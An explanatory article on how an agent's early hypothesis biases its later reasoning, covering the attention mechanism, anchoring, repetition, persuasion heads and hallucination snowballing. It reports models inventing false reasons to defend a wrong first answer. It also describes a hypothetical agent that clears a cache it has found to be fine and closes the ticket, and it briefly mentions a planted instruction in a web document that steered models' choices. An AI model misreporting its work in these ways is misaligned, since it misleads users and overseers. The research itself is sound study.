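# How an early hypothesis biases the later reasoning of language model agents

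## How a language model agent reads its own earlier text

A language model is a program that computes how a text is likely to continue. A language model agent is a model that runs in a loop. It reasons in writing, calls tools such as a search engine or a command line, reads the results, and repeats these steps until it has an answer. Everything it writes becomes part of what it reads next. An early hypothesis is a tentative answer or explanation that enters the text before most of the evidence. It may come from the model, a user or another source. Because the agent reads the hypothesis again at later steps, it can affect which evidence the agent looks for and how the agent interprets that evidence.

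For example, an agent might have to fix an online shop that, according to the bug report, has shown some customers old prices since Tuesday's release. The agent writes "the cache is probably stale", meaning that a store of saved copies still holds last week's data. It then calls a tool to inspect the cached copy of one affected product, and the tool returns the old price, saved forty seconds earlier. A copy that recent should show the new price if the database had it, so the fault is more likely to be in the job that should have loaded new prices into the database than in the cache. When the model generates its next sentence, its input is one continuous text containing the bug report, its own remark about the cache, its tool call and the result.

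### The agent loop

A model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words, each with its own number. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software around it draws one of them, appends it and runs the model again. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the probability of a whole text as a product:

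P(t₁, …, tₙ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

The probability a language model assigns to each token depends on all the text before it, whoever wrote that text. Labels in the same sequence of tokens mark which parts came from the user, a tool or the model, and a model can learn in training to treat those parts differently.

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) gave the agent loop its usual form, in which written thoughts alternate with actions and observations. In the paper's notation, a thought âₜ turns the context cₜ at step t into cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ, âₜ). The thought affects only what the model reads afterwards, not the outside world. It is useful because it can carry a plan or a fact from a long page into later steps.

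They also found a drawback when they examined runs by hand on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each need several Wikipedia passages. Invented facts accounted for 56% of the failures when the model reasoned without tools, and for none when it used the loop. Reasoning errors, however, rose from 16% of failures to 47%. Part of that rise occurred because the shares have to sum to 100%. But one frequent error, in which the model kept repeating its earlier thoughts and actions and could not stop, occurred only in the loop.

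Current agents keep the design of that 2022 model. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains that after each tool call, OpenAI's programming agent Codex adds the model's reasoning, the call and the output to the end of its input. The old prompt remains an exact prefix of the new one so that the server can reuse earlier computation. In the shop example, the remark about the cache would stay in the input word for word at every later step.

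The agent's earlier text stays in its input until the total outgrows the context window, the maximum number of tokens (input and output together) that a model can handle in one call. Agents then use compaction, which replaces the history with a shorter version. According to Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, the model in the programming agent Claude Code summarises its own history, keeping design decisions and unresolved bugs and discarding redundant tool outputs. Such a summary could keep "stale cache" as an open problem but lose the timestamp that was evidence against it.

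### Attention, the causal mask and the residual stream

Most of today's language models are transformers, neural networks built from a stack of layers. At each token position, the model keeps a vector called the residual stream. Each layer reads from this vector, computes an update and adds it back. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into probabilities for the next token.

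Information moves from one position to another through attention heads. A head at position i gives a weight aᵢⱼ to each position j that it can see, larger where the content is more relevant by a measure the model has learned, and the weights sum to one. In the notation of Ferrando and colleagues, slightly simplified, the head then adds this to the residual stream at i:

Σ aᵢⱼ xⱼ W, summed over all j ≤ i

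Here xⱼ is the residual-stream vector at position j, and W is a learned matrix that determines what the head copies. The other main component, the feed-forward network, works on each position separately.

The condition j ≤ i is the causal mask, which lets each token attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. In the shop agent's text, the vectors at "the cache is probably stale" depend only on those words and the text before them, so the later timestamp cannot change them. Tokens after the timestamp can attend to both the guess and the timestamp, so the model can still correct itself, but only at those later positions, where every attention head can still read the uncorrected guess. How much weight the early text gets has to be calculated and measured.

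An experiment without agents shows that the mask affects accuracy. In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) sent seven commercial models the same prompt twice, so that every token in the second copy could attend to the whole of the first. With reasoning off, accuracy rose significantly in 47 of 70 comparisons and fell significantly in none, at a lenient threshold of p < 0.1. When asked to name the 25th person in a list of 50, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite improved from 21% to 97%. Padding the prompt with full stops to the same length brought no improvement, which rules out length as the explanation. *PARTREP* (2026) repeats only part of the prompt and reports gains in open models up to Gemma 4.

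When Leviathan and colleagues asked the models to reason step by step, nearly all of the benefit of repeating the prompt disappeared, with 5 wins, 1 loss and 22 ties. Their explanation is that reasoning often starts by restating the question, which already gives the model a second copy to read. So reading its own earlier text can help a model, even though it can also carry a bad guess forward.

### Patching and ablation

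When a model's answer agrees with its earlier guess, the guess may have influenced the answer, or the same evidence may have led to both. Researchers can test which explanation is right by altering the model's internal states while it runs.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) give a simple example of patching in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. A researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its internal states. The researcher then runs it on "The Colosseum is in", but overwrites the state at one place, such as the output of one layer, with the saved one. If this makes "Paris" more likely relative to "Rome", that place carries information about the landmark. Because the two prompts share their language, grammar and topic, the test detects only what differs between them. For the shop agent, one would use two transcripts that differ in a single word, "cache" in one and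 "database" in the other.

Copying a state from the intact run into a corrupted run tests whether that state is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying the corrupted state into the intact run tests whether the behaviour needs the original state. The two tests can give different results. For example, if a behaviour requires two components at once, corrupting either one breaks it, but restoring only one does not bring it back.

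Ablation removes a state or a part of it. Researchers may set the state to zero or, usually better, to its average over many texts, because zeros can push the model into conditions it never meets in normal use. They can also remove a single direction and leave the rest. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, who measures how a model's own yes-or-no answer shifts its next one, uses this edit:

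h ← h − ((h · u) − m) u

The vector h is the residual stream at some position, u is a unit vector, h · u is the component of h along u, and m is a reference value for that component, such as its average in ordinary text. The part of h perpendicular to u does not change.

A component can contribute to a model's output even if ablating it has little effect. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads, which become active when another head fails and, in one study, restored about 70% of the lost effect. Heimersheim and Nanda also warn that a patching result may not hold for kinds of prompts that the experiment didn't test.

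### When influence counts as bias

It is reasonable for an early hypothesis to influence an agent's later reasoning. Without a hypothesis, the agent would not know where to look first, and an agent that dropped a well-supported diagnosis at the first odd log line would be of little use. Judging whether a hypothesis has too much influence requires a standard for how much is right.

Bayes' rule supplies one. For two rival explanations, in odds form:

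odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the first explanation is true, divided by its probability if the second is true. Suppose that, from the bug report alone, the odds are 3 to 1 that the cause is the stale cache rather than the failed price job, and that there are no other possible causes. Suppose also that a copy only forty seconds old would show the old price one time in ten if the cache were at fault (there might be a second cache behind the first) and eight times in ten if the job had failed. The likelihood ratio is then 1/8. The new odds are 3 × 1/8 = 3/8, so the probability of a stale cache drops from 75% to about 27%.

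Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition (1.10 − 2.08 = −0.98). This is one reason to measure a model's leaning in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of two answers. Armstrong uses this measure for the answers "yes" and "no".

Bias here means that an early hypothesis influences later reasoning more than the evidence behind it warrants. An agent that still puts the cache at 60% after seeing the timestamp is biased. An estimate of 27% is reasonable, even though an agent starting from even odds would have reached 11%, because the bug report justified a higher starting point. An agent can also be right to barely change its estimate. If earlier tests had favoured the cache by 99 to 1, weak contrary evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1/2 should leave it at 98%.

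The sentence "the cache is probably stale" should not change an ideal reasoner's 3 to 1 odds, because the model inferred it from the bug report and it adds no new evidence. If the agent ends with higher odds on the cache merely because the sentence is in its context, the excess is bias. But real models do a limited amount of computation per token, so a written step can hold a result that the model could not have reached in one go. Using that result in later tokens is useful, though the step is only as trustworthy as the reasoning behind it.

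A user's hypothesis is a different case because the user may know something relevant. Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, gave search agents a user's tentative answer before they began. Correct suggestions generally improved accuracy, and wrong ones lowered it in several models. Xiao and Yu point out that this drop is compatible with trust in the user or sycophancy (a tendency to agree with whoever is asking), as well as with confirmation bias. Some deference may be reasonable, because an experimenter may know that a planted suggestion is uninformative, but the agent lacks that information.

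Exact likelihoods are known only in invented examples, so experimenters hold the evidence fixed and vary the hypothesis, its position, or its apparent author. If the answers differ, whatever they varied influenced the model. To call that influence bias, they need a further argument, for instance that the model already had all the information behind the hypothesis, or that the agent had seen decisive evidence and still answered wrongly.

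### Seeking, reading and acting on evidence

An agent that holds on to a wrong hypothesis can fail in its search, in its interpretation or in its decision. The shop agent might look only at cache logs and never query the database. It might see the fresh timestamp and write that the server's clock must be off. Or it might correctly write that the cache looks fine, then clear it anyway and close the ticket. The price job stays broken in all three cases, but an instruction to search more widely would help only in the first, where the agent never found the evidence.

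Final answers alone don't show which of these failures occurred, so Xiao and Yu also recorded whether a search returned a document with evidence against the planted hypothesis and whether the agent opened it. These records identify cases where the agent failed to seek out the evidence. If an agent opened the document and still answered wrongly, it may have misread the evidence, or read it correctly and not acted on it. Distinguishing these two cases requires examining the reasoning trace, which is the text a model writes before its answer or action, or the model's internal states.

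An experimenter studying how agents seek evidence can also mistake a sensible test for a biased one, because whether a test is biased depends on the alternatives. Checking the cache first looks like a search for confirmation, but it was sensible at 3 to 1, and it produced the evidence against the cache. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) note the same problem in the human study on which they model their own. In 1960 the psychologist Peter Wason told 29 people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 obeyed a hidden rule and let them test other triples. The rule was any three increasing numbers. People whose first announced rule was wrong had made 0.24 tests that contradicted their current guess for every test that fitted it, compared with 1.79 for people whose first announced rule was right. Later researchers objected that a test that fits a guess can also refute it, if the true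 rule is narrower than the guess.

### Borrowed names

The terms "confirmation bias", the tendency to seek evidence that supports a belief over evidence that challenges it, and "anchoring", the tendency to give too much weight to whatever one meets first, come from human psychology. Applied to agents, they describe behaviour, which is why Xiao and Yu speak of "behavioral signatures". A person and a model may both favour a first impression, but this is weak evidence that the cause is the same, because possible causes such as a model's causal mask or a person's wish to protect their reputation apply to only one of them.

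Self-consistency pressure is a model's tendency to agree with what it has already written, which can make it unlikely to reverse itself. The method called self-consistency is almost the opposite. It samples many separate answers to one question and keeps the majority answer. Yao and colleagues used it as a baseline with 21 reasoning traces per question, which raised accuracy on HotpotQA from 29.4% to 33.4%. The model generates each trace independently, so a bad first guess in one cannot spread to the others.

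## How attention carries early text forward

An early sentence can affect the next token in two ways. An attention head at the last position can attend to the sentence directly, or it can attend to a later token whose vector contains information from the sentence because a head in an earlier layer copied it there. The causal mask lets information move only from earlier positions to later ones, so a token near the start of the text has more routes to the last position than a token near the end. The number of routes also grows with each layer.

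### A calculation with four tokens

Consider a toy model that reads a text of four tokens, where each token attends equally to itself and to every token before it. Each layer replaces a token's vector with the average of the vectors that token attends to. To keep the arithmetic short, the model has no feed-forward networks or residual connections, which preserve a token's old vector by adding it to the layer's output.

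After one layer, the first token accounts for all of position 1, 1/2 of position 2, 1/3 of position 3 and 1/4 of position 4. The second layer averages those mixtures, so the first token's share at position 4 becomes:

(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4) / 4 = 25/48, or 52%

By the same step, its share is 3/4 at position 2 and 11/18 at position 3. A third layer gives:

(1 + 3/4 + 11/18 + 25/48) / 4 = 415/576, or 72%

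The first token gains influence because it can attend only to itself. Its representation takes in nothing from other tokens, and each layer passes more of it to the other positions.

In *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, Chowdhury (2026) derives an exact formula for any number of tokens and layers and extends it to residual connections. In the extended model, each layer's new vector is 1 − α times the old vector plus α times the average. The last two rows below use α = 1/2.

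| Make-up of the last token's vector | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One layer | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Two layers | 52% | 27% | 15% | 6% |
| Three layers | 72% | 20% | 6% | 2% |
| Three layers, with residual connections | 38% | 22% | 16% | 24% |
| Same, but in the last layer token 4 attends only to token 3 | 29% | 21% | 30% | 20% |

With residual connections, the last token keeps much of its own content, and token 3 has the smallest share. The bottom row imitates learned attention, whose weights depend on content. If token 3 is the decisive evidence and the last layer attends only to it, token 3 has the largest share. Token 1 still supplies 29%, partly because the vector at position 3 already contained some of token 1.

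These shares describe where a vector came from, not how it affects the answer. A trained model multiplies the vectors by learned matrices at every layer, so a small share can affect the answer more than a large one.

### The pull of early and recent positions

A model has a position bias if a token's influence depends on its position, regardless of its content. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* that the trend in the first three rows continues. In a causal network with attention only, the first token's share of every position approaches 100% as the number of layers t grows. The share of a later token, at position j, shrinks at least as fast as a constant times (1 − (j − 1)ε)ᵗ, where ε is a small positive number. The proof requires bounded weight matrices and uses the fact that softmax, the function that turns relevance scores into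 attention weights, never produces a weight of exactly zero, so every layer mixes in a little more of the first token.

Most models also encode distance in a way that favours nearby tokens, which works against this trend. Wu and colleagues study an encoding that subtracts m from the relevance score for each token of distance. They find that in a model with t layers, total influence peaks at a distance of about t/(eᵐ − 1). With 30 layers and m = 0.1, the peak is about 285 tokens back. More layers move the peak towards the start of the text, and a stronger penalty moves it towards the end.

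They also trained small attention-only networks to find the matching item among eight, then swapped the contents of two positions and compared accuracy before and after. Since the content was the same both times, any difference came from position. With every encoding tested, deeper networks favoured early positions more. But the networks did best at both ends and worst in the middle only if the training data had favoured both ends.

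In *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) measured how much a small change in each input token affected the probability of the predicted next token in ten open models with 3 to 176 billion parameters. The resulting curves were often U-shaped, with the most influence at the beginning and end of the text, and did not collapse onto the first token. Under the attention-only theory, the predicted influence would have to move by an average of 62% of the text's length to match the measured curves. Including residual connections, with a strength measured separately for each layer, reduced this distance to 9%. Fixing the strength at one half, as in the table above, left it at 60%, so the table's toy numbers show only the direction of the effect.

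Researchers disagree about how much of the U comes from the architecture. Chowdhury found it in a 24-layer network with random weights, both with and without positional encoding. The gap between the strongest and weakest positions was a factor of about 100 in that network and about 1,000 in its trained version. Chowdhury calls the pattern a "structural inevitability". *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers* (2026) disputes that the architecture guarantees it. Early tokens, for instance, have an advantage only if their effects do not cancel out across layers and inputs.

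An early hypothesis comes after the first token, so being early doesn't by itself make it strong. In the shop agent's context, the system's instructions and the bug report come before the remark about the cache, and every tool result adds more text after it. If influence follows a U-shaped curve, the remark soon sits in the weak middle while the newest tool result sits at the strong end. From position alone, we would therefore expect the agent to give up its guess fairly easily. If it doesn't, the likelier causes are what the guess says, how often the agent repeats it, and how it changes the processing of later text. The U-shaped curve describes only influence, and Herasimchyk and colleagues leave open how it relates to accuracy on real tasks.

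### Heavy attention to the first token

Attention heads in language models often put most of their weight on the first token, a pattern called the attention sink. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) shows that the vectors heads copy from this token are much smaller than those they copy from other tokens, so the pattern is not strong evidence that models overvalue early text. For example, if a head gives the first token 80% of its weight and a timestamp 20%, and the vectors it copies from them have lengths 0.1 and 1, the first token contributes 0.08 and the timestamp 0.2.

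A head's attention weights must sum to one even when nothing in the text is relevant to it, and it can harmlessly put the surplus on a token with little to copy. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, argue that models learn the sink because it prevents over-mixing, in which the vectors at different positions blend too much. On this account, heavy attention to the first token slows the averaging that the toy calculation relies on. Wu and colleagues link the sink to their theorem, but it concerns the attention weights and treats the content that the heads copy as a separate factor. Attention weights alone therefore don't show whether a head's attention to an early hypothesis affects the answer.

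### Copying heads

Some heads strongly affect what a model writes, and they depend more on matching text than on position. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes induction heads, which continue a pattern that has occurred before. If token A was followed by B earlier in the text and A appears again, the induction head makes B more likely. A head in an earlier layer records in the vector at B that the preceding token was A. When A appears again, the induction head uses this record to attend to B's position and copies B. If the shop agent has written "the cache is probably stale" and starts another sentence with "the cache is probably", such heads would favour "stale".

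*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tests the importance of induction heads by ablating them on artificial token sequences. When the output of all induction heads was set to zero, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters predicted the next token no better than chance, and a 3-billion-parameter model did much worse. Removing the same number of randomly chosen other heads made little difference.

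An agent rarely repeats itself word for word, though, and may write "outdated copies" where it first wrote "stale cache". *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) distinguishes attention heads that copy tokens from heads that copy concepts. In Llama-2-7b, removing the token-copying heads did not affect how well the model produced synonyms for words in a list. In Pythia, a model with much less training, removing such heads also impaired translation and synonym production, so the two kinds of head may not be fully separate in that model.

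Attention heads that copy earlier text can favour any text that matches, whether it is a hypothesis near the start or a recent tool result. The wording of the current sentence helps determine which one they copy. If an agent phrases each new thought in terms of its first guess, these heads can copy that guess more often.

### Irrelevant numbers

Anchoring experiments test whether early text can change a model's answer even if the text contains no evidence. In *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025) used the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 to draft 100 questions, which people then filtered and checked. In 60 of them, the model being tested first judges whether a quantity, such as the number of fjords in Norway, is higher or lower than a given figure, and then estimates it. The other 40 begin with an irrelevant sentence, for example that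 a slot machine stopped on 114, followed by a question about, for example, the weight of a pelican.

They usually sampled 100 answers per condition. A higher-or-lower question counted as anchored if the high and low figures led to significantly different answers and the medians differed by more than 40% of the gap between the figures. A slot-machine question counted if the sentence changed the answers significantly and by more than 20% on average. Across eleven models from 2024 and 2025, the share of anchored questions ranged from 22% for Qwen3-235B, a large reasoning model, to 61% for Qwen2.5-0.5B, the smallest model.

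The slot-machine questions are the better test of bias, because the figure in a higher-or-lower question could be a hint from the person asking. They had less effect on most models. GPT-4o showed anchoring on 37% of the higher-or-lower questions and 13% of the slot-machine ones. However, the second measure is flawed because it uses absolute differences, which count an answer that moves away from 114 as much as one that moves towards it.

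Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, also tested the direction of the shift. They gave four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters 100 questions, each with nine possible answers. The prompts included a slot-machine number, which the control prompts replaced with a string of Xs of the same token length. In all four models, low numbers lowered the average answer and high numbers raised it. The shift was between 2% and 20% of the range of answers. *Anchors in the Machine* (2025) likewise reports mostly positive effects in six open models, with large differences between them.

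To find where in the network this happens, Huang and colleagues patched Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, on ten questions that had shown anchoring. The states at the figure and at the words "higher" and "lower" mattered only before the middle layers, and the state at the model's one-word reply hardly mattered. They conclude that anchoring is shallow, but patching the state at the figure's position can only show at which layer the information leaves that position. Later layers can still use the information once attention heads have copied it elsewhere.

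Owusu and colleagues instead traced connections between components, and found that the important ones started in earlier layers in Llama and in the middle-to-late layers in Qwen. Within each model, the layers were nearly the same for high and low numbers. Keeping the highest-ranked connections in their unanchored state recovered 92% to 97% of the anchoring effect, averaged over selections of different sizes. Doing the same with whole components recovered 60% to 71%. The effect therefore seems to lie more in how components pass information to one another than in a few biased heads.

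Huang and colleagues also tried to reduce anchoring in two models. Their most successful method was to ask the model to set out a standard for judging the question before answering. This reduced the share of anchored questions from 35% to 25% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct the share stayed at about 40%, because anchoring fell on the higher-or-lower questions but rose on the slot-machine ones. Telling the models to think carefully did not help, and giving them a chance to revise their answers raised the share to 38% in Llama and 48% in Qwen. Only fine-tuning on unanchored conversations lowered the share in both models, by one and three percentage points.

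### Repeating an assertion

An anchor usually appears once, but an agent may restate its hypothesis at every step. An exact copy of an earlier statement adds no evidence, so it should not change the odds that the hypothesis is true. If ten statements were instead independent evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 2, together they would multiply those odds by 1,024.

In *Not All Answers Are Contextually Persuadable*, Hu, Luo and colleagues (2026) studied such copies using prompts that consist of a question, the same asserted answer repeated N times, and a cue to answer. They prove that as N grows, the vector from which the model predicts its answer approaches a fixed limit. The central step is that attention takes a weighted average, so one more copy hardly changes the result when copies already make up nearly all of the text. The proof assumes an unlimited context window, bounded vectors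 and rotary positional encoding, a common way of encoding distance.

The limit differs from question to question. If the asserted answer scores higher than the original answer at the limit, enough repetition will flip the model's choice. If it scores lower, the model keeps the original answer however often the prompt repeats the assertion. Hu and colleagues observed that some answers flipped almost at once, some only after many copies, and some never.

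Hu and colleagues checked the theory on six models with up to 7 billion parameters and three sets of questions. They report that typically 66% to 95% of layers had practically stopped changing after 1,000 repetitions. The exception was Qwen2.5-1.5B on one set, where only 48% of attention layers and 34% of feed-forward layers had done so.

The effect of repetition is bounded in these models and does not build up like evidence. Repetition can still do harm, because the first or second copy may be enough to change an answer. An agent's restatements also differ from the copies in this experiment because they vary in wording, are separated by tool results, and may each add new arguments for the hypothesis.

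### Heads that persuasion redirects

Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, traced the effect of one early passage through a network step by step. They gave models from four open families factual questions with four options. They placed either a neutral sentence or a passage arguing for a wrong option before the options. For the patching tests, they kept only the questions that a model answered correctly after the neutral sentence and wrongly after the passage.

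Researchers patched the output of one component at a time from the neutral run into the persuasive run. Nearly all the recovery of the correct answer came from a few attention heads in the middle layers, which they call decision heads. In Llama-3, restoring the output of a single head raised the probability of the correct answer by 47 percentage points on average. Restoring only that head's attention weights, while leaving the content it copied as it was in the persuasive run, raised the probability by 42 points. The head copies whichever option it attends to, and the persuasive passage changes the answer mainly by redirecting its attention.

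The redirection depends largely on one direction in the vectors at the option tokens. When Sun and colleagues added this direction to the information that the decision heads use to choose among the options, the models chose the targeted option more often. Adding random directions had almost no effect. Heads several layers earlier attend to keywords in the passage, such as the name of the wrong answer, and then write the direction into the option tokens. Patching those earlier layers changed the model's answers, but much less when the researchers held the decision heads' attention fixed.

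Under the causal mask, the option tokens could absorb the passage's keywords only because the passage came first. This advantage of early text does not depend on the U-shaped curve. In the shop example, the earlier remark about the cache can affect the vector at the timestamp, but not the reverse. The hypothesis may already have changed how the model represents the counter-evidence before a later head attends to it. To confirm this for agents, an experimenter would have to give them the same hypothesis and evidence in both orders.

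Sun and colleagues also trained a small correction to the decision heads. On new questions, it raised accuracy under persuasion by 12 to 41 percentage points, depending on the model, and preserved at least 95% of the correct answers the models gave without persuasion. It was less precise in a second task, in which models chose the best of four web documents and one document contained a planted instruction to favour it. The correction reduced how often the models chose that document by 29 to 47 percentage points, but it also changed 18% to 32% of their choices when there was no planted instruction. All of these tests are multiple-choice, so they don't show whether the same heads matter when an agent writes freely. The persuasive text also came from someone else, whereas Armstrong's yes-or-no experiments concern words the model wrote itself.

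## A wrong first answer and the false reasons that follow it

The misleading passage in Sun and colleagues' persuasion experiments came from outside the model, but a model's own words can also mislead it. If a model gives a wrong answer and then explains it, the explanation has to contain something false, and may include claims that the model would reject elsewhere. Zhang, Press and colleagues named this pattern hallucination snowballing in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023). A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact.

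### Defending a wrong yes or no

Zhang and colleagues wrote three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions. In the first set, each question asks whether a number between 1,000 and 20,000 is prime, and the correct answer is always yes. In the second, each question asks whether any US senator represented a given state and attended a given college, and the correct answer is always no. In the third, each question lists twelve one-way flights among fourteen cities and asks whether a series of flights leads from one city to another, and the correct answer is again always no. To defend a wrong answer, a model therefore has to invent something easy to check, such as a factor, a senator or a flight.

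These questions are hard to answer in one word, because testing a prime or tracing a route takes more steps in sequence than a transformer can carry out for a single token. Even so, GPT-4 began with "Yes" or "No" 96% of the time and ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, 98% of the time. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that training and evaluation reward guessing over admitting uncertainty, which would explain why a model ventures an answer at all. About 9,677, GPT-4 wrote that it is not prime because it equals 13 × 745. (That product is 9,685.)

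The researchers then asked the same model about the false claim from each explanation in a new session, without the original question or answer. In the new session, GPT-4 answered that 13 does not divide 9,677.

| Question set | ChatGPT: wrong answers | ChatGPT: own false claims rejected | GPT-4: wrong answers | GPT-4: own false claims rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Primes | 67.8% | 36.9% | 74.8% | 92.5% |
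| Senators | 30.6% | 68.6% | 87.0% | 74.3% |
| Flights | 82.0% | 96.6% | 88.4% | 94.3% |
| Average | 60.1% | 67.4% | 83.4% | 87.0% |

(The paper's own count for ChatGPT on senators, 98 of 153, would make 64% rather than 68.6%.)

The error rates are a poor measure of ability, because the correct answer is the same word throughout each set. A model that tends to answer "No" when asked whether a number is prime will get most of the primes wrong, however well it can calculate. The rejection rates show that GPT-4 could recognise 87% of its false claims as false, so missing knowledge does not explain most of them.

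The comparison between the two sessions does not isolate the effect of the wrong first word, because the question differs as well as the preceding text. The question in the new session is easier, since it asks only about one named factor. On primes, the right reply is also always "No", so a lean towards "No" would look like recognition of the error. That can't explain ChatGPT's 37%, but it could account for some of GPT-4's 93%. Zhang and colleagues suggest, as a hypothesis, that the model invents reasons in order to stay consistent with its first word.

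The pattern also appeared in a third model and with other decoding methods. The conference version of the study, by Zhang, Press and colleagues (2024), added the open model Llama-2-70B-chat, which rejected 94% of its own false claims. More random sampling hardly helped, and GPT-4 still got 82% of the questions wrong. Beam search did not remove the problem either, although it keeps several candidate continuations and could in principle drop one that began badly.

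### Runs of false claims in larger models

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, looked for snowballing in longer answers. Four models from the open Qwen3 family, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, wrote freely about a wide range of topics. Anthropic's model Claude, equipped with web search, divided each response into single factual claims and labelled them supported or unsupported. Chakrabarti then calculated a relative risk for neighbouring claims:

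relative risk = P(next claim unsupported | this claim unsupported) / P(next claim unsupported | this claim supported)

A value of 1 would mean that an unsupported claim makes the next claim no more or less likely to be unsupported. The measured value rose from 1.28 in the smallest model to 2.85 in the largest.

But errors can occur together without one causing another, because some topics are harder than others. Suppose a model gets 10% of claims wrong on familiar topics and 90% wrong on obscure ones, that half the topics are obscure, and that claims within a topic are independent. The next claim on the same topic is then wrong 82% of the time after a wrong claim and 18% of the time after a right one. The relative risk is 4.6, even though no error caused another.

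Chakrabarti's second measure reduces this problem by using only mixed responses, which contain at least one supported and one unsupported claim. A mixed response implies partial knowledge of the topic. By this measure, the relative risk rose from 1.08 to 1.71. The percentages in the table are the shares of claims that were unsupported.

| Parameters | All responses: after supported | All: after unsupported | All: relative risk | Mixed responses: after supported | Mixed: after unsupported | Mixed: relative risk |
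| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.6 billion | 74% | 95% | 1.28 | 74% | 80% | 1.08 |
| 1.7 billion | 44% | 84% | 1.93 | 48% | 68% | 1.40 |
| 4 billion | 33% | 75% | 2.25 | 39% | 60% | 1.54 |
| 8 billion | 23% | 65% | 2.85 | 29% | 50% | 1.71 |

The paper's subtitle is *Hallucinations Snowball Faster in Bigger Language Models*, but whether they do depends on the measure. Larger models made fewer unsupported claims, whether the previous claim was supported or not. In mixed responses, the rate of unsupported claims was higher after an unsupported claim than after a supported one, by 6 percentage points in the smallest model and 20 or 21 in the other three. Across all responses, an unsupported claim multiplied the odds that the next would be unsupported by between 6 and 7 at every model size. In mixed responses, it multiplied them by 1.4 in the smallest model and 2.3 to 2.4 in the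 rest. The relative risk rises with model size mostly because its denominator, the rate after a supported claim, shrinks. The safer conclusion is that the extra risk after an unsupported claim does not go away as models get larger, at least up to 8 billion parameters.

The same caution applies to a result about position within a response. From the 0.6-billion to the 32-billion-parameter model, the share of claims that were unsupported at the start of a response fell from 63% to 11%, while the relative rise in that share from start to end grew from 14% to 153%. In log-odds, the slope was 0.40 at 0.6 billion parameters, 1.00 at 4 billion and 1.14 at 32 billion.

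Restricting the sample to mixed responses is also an imperfect control. A response can cover a familiar part of a topic and then an obscure one, so errors can still cluster in the obscure part. The restriction also pushes the relative risk down, because an unsupported claim can never follow another in a mixed response with only two claims. It removed 70% of the claim pairs for the smallest model but only 25% for the largest, so part of the rise from 1.08 to 1.71 may come from the selection.

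Chakrabarti also tried to show causation with an intervention that used a larger model as a reference. At each step, the intervention made the smaller model's departures from the reference more even across candidate tokens while keeping the average departure the same. Applied between two consecutive unsupported claims, it prevented 21% to 60% of the second ones, depending on the model and setting. But Chakrabarti had selected passages in which the second claim was unsupported in the original run. Any intervention partly resamples the text, and some new samples will be supported by chance. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the intervention prevented 33% to 39% of second errors, but in mixed responses half of the claims that followed an unsupported one were supported without any intervention. Resampling the same passages without the correction would show how much of the drop is due to chance.

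The study gives a reason that false claims are hard to catch from the model's own probabilities. At the start of the first false claim, the model's uncertainty about the next token jumps, then falls halfway back within a single token. Its disagreement with the reference model also jumps, but takes about three to five tokens to fall halfway back. Semantic entropy, a detector that samples many answers and measures how much their meanings differ, scored later false claims 28% to 34% lower than the first.

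### Why a reversal is improbable

Zhang and colleagues attribute snowballing to training. People who answer a question with "No" usually go on to explain why. They rarely take the answer back in published text, partly because they delete their mistakes before anyone else reads them. A model that learns to predict such text will give a high probability to a defence of the stated answer and a low one to a reversal, a tendency called self-consistency pressure.

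Suppose that 2 in 100 writers who state "No, it is not prime" later retract it. A model that has learned this frequency will retract about 2% of its own wrong answers and defend the rest. That rate may suit writers who are seldom wrong, but GPT-4 gave the wrong answer for about 75% of the primes. How often people retract their statements in its training text is no guide to how often GPT-4 should. Zhang and colleagues connect this to exposure bias, a mismatch that arises because a model continues other people's text in training but has to continue its own in use, errors included.

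Saying that revision "reads as contradiction" to a model means only that a text stating "9,677 is not prime" and then "9,677 is prime" is improbable. It does not imply that the model experiences anything, such as the embarrassment that might keep a person from backing down. *MM-Snowball* (2026), which plants falsehoods in conversations about images, describes a "consistency bias" by which models minimise perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is, by agreeing with their context. "Minimise" is slightly misleading, since a model that samples its next token doesn't search for the most probable text overall.

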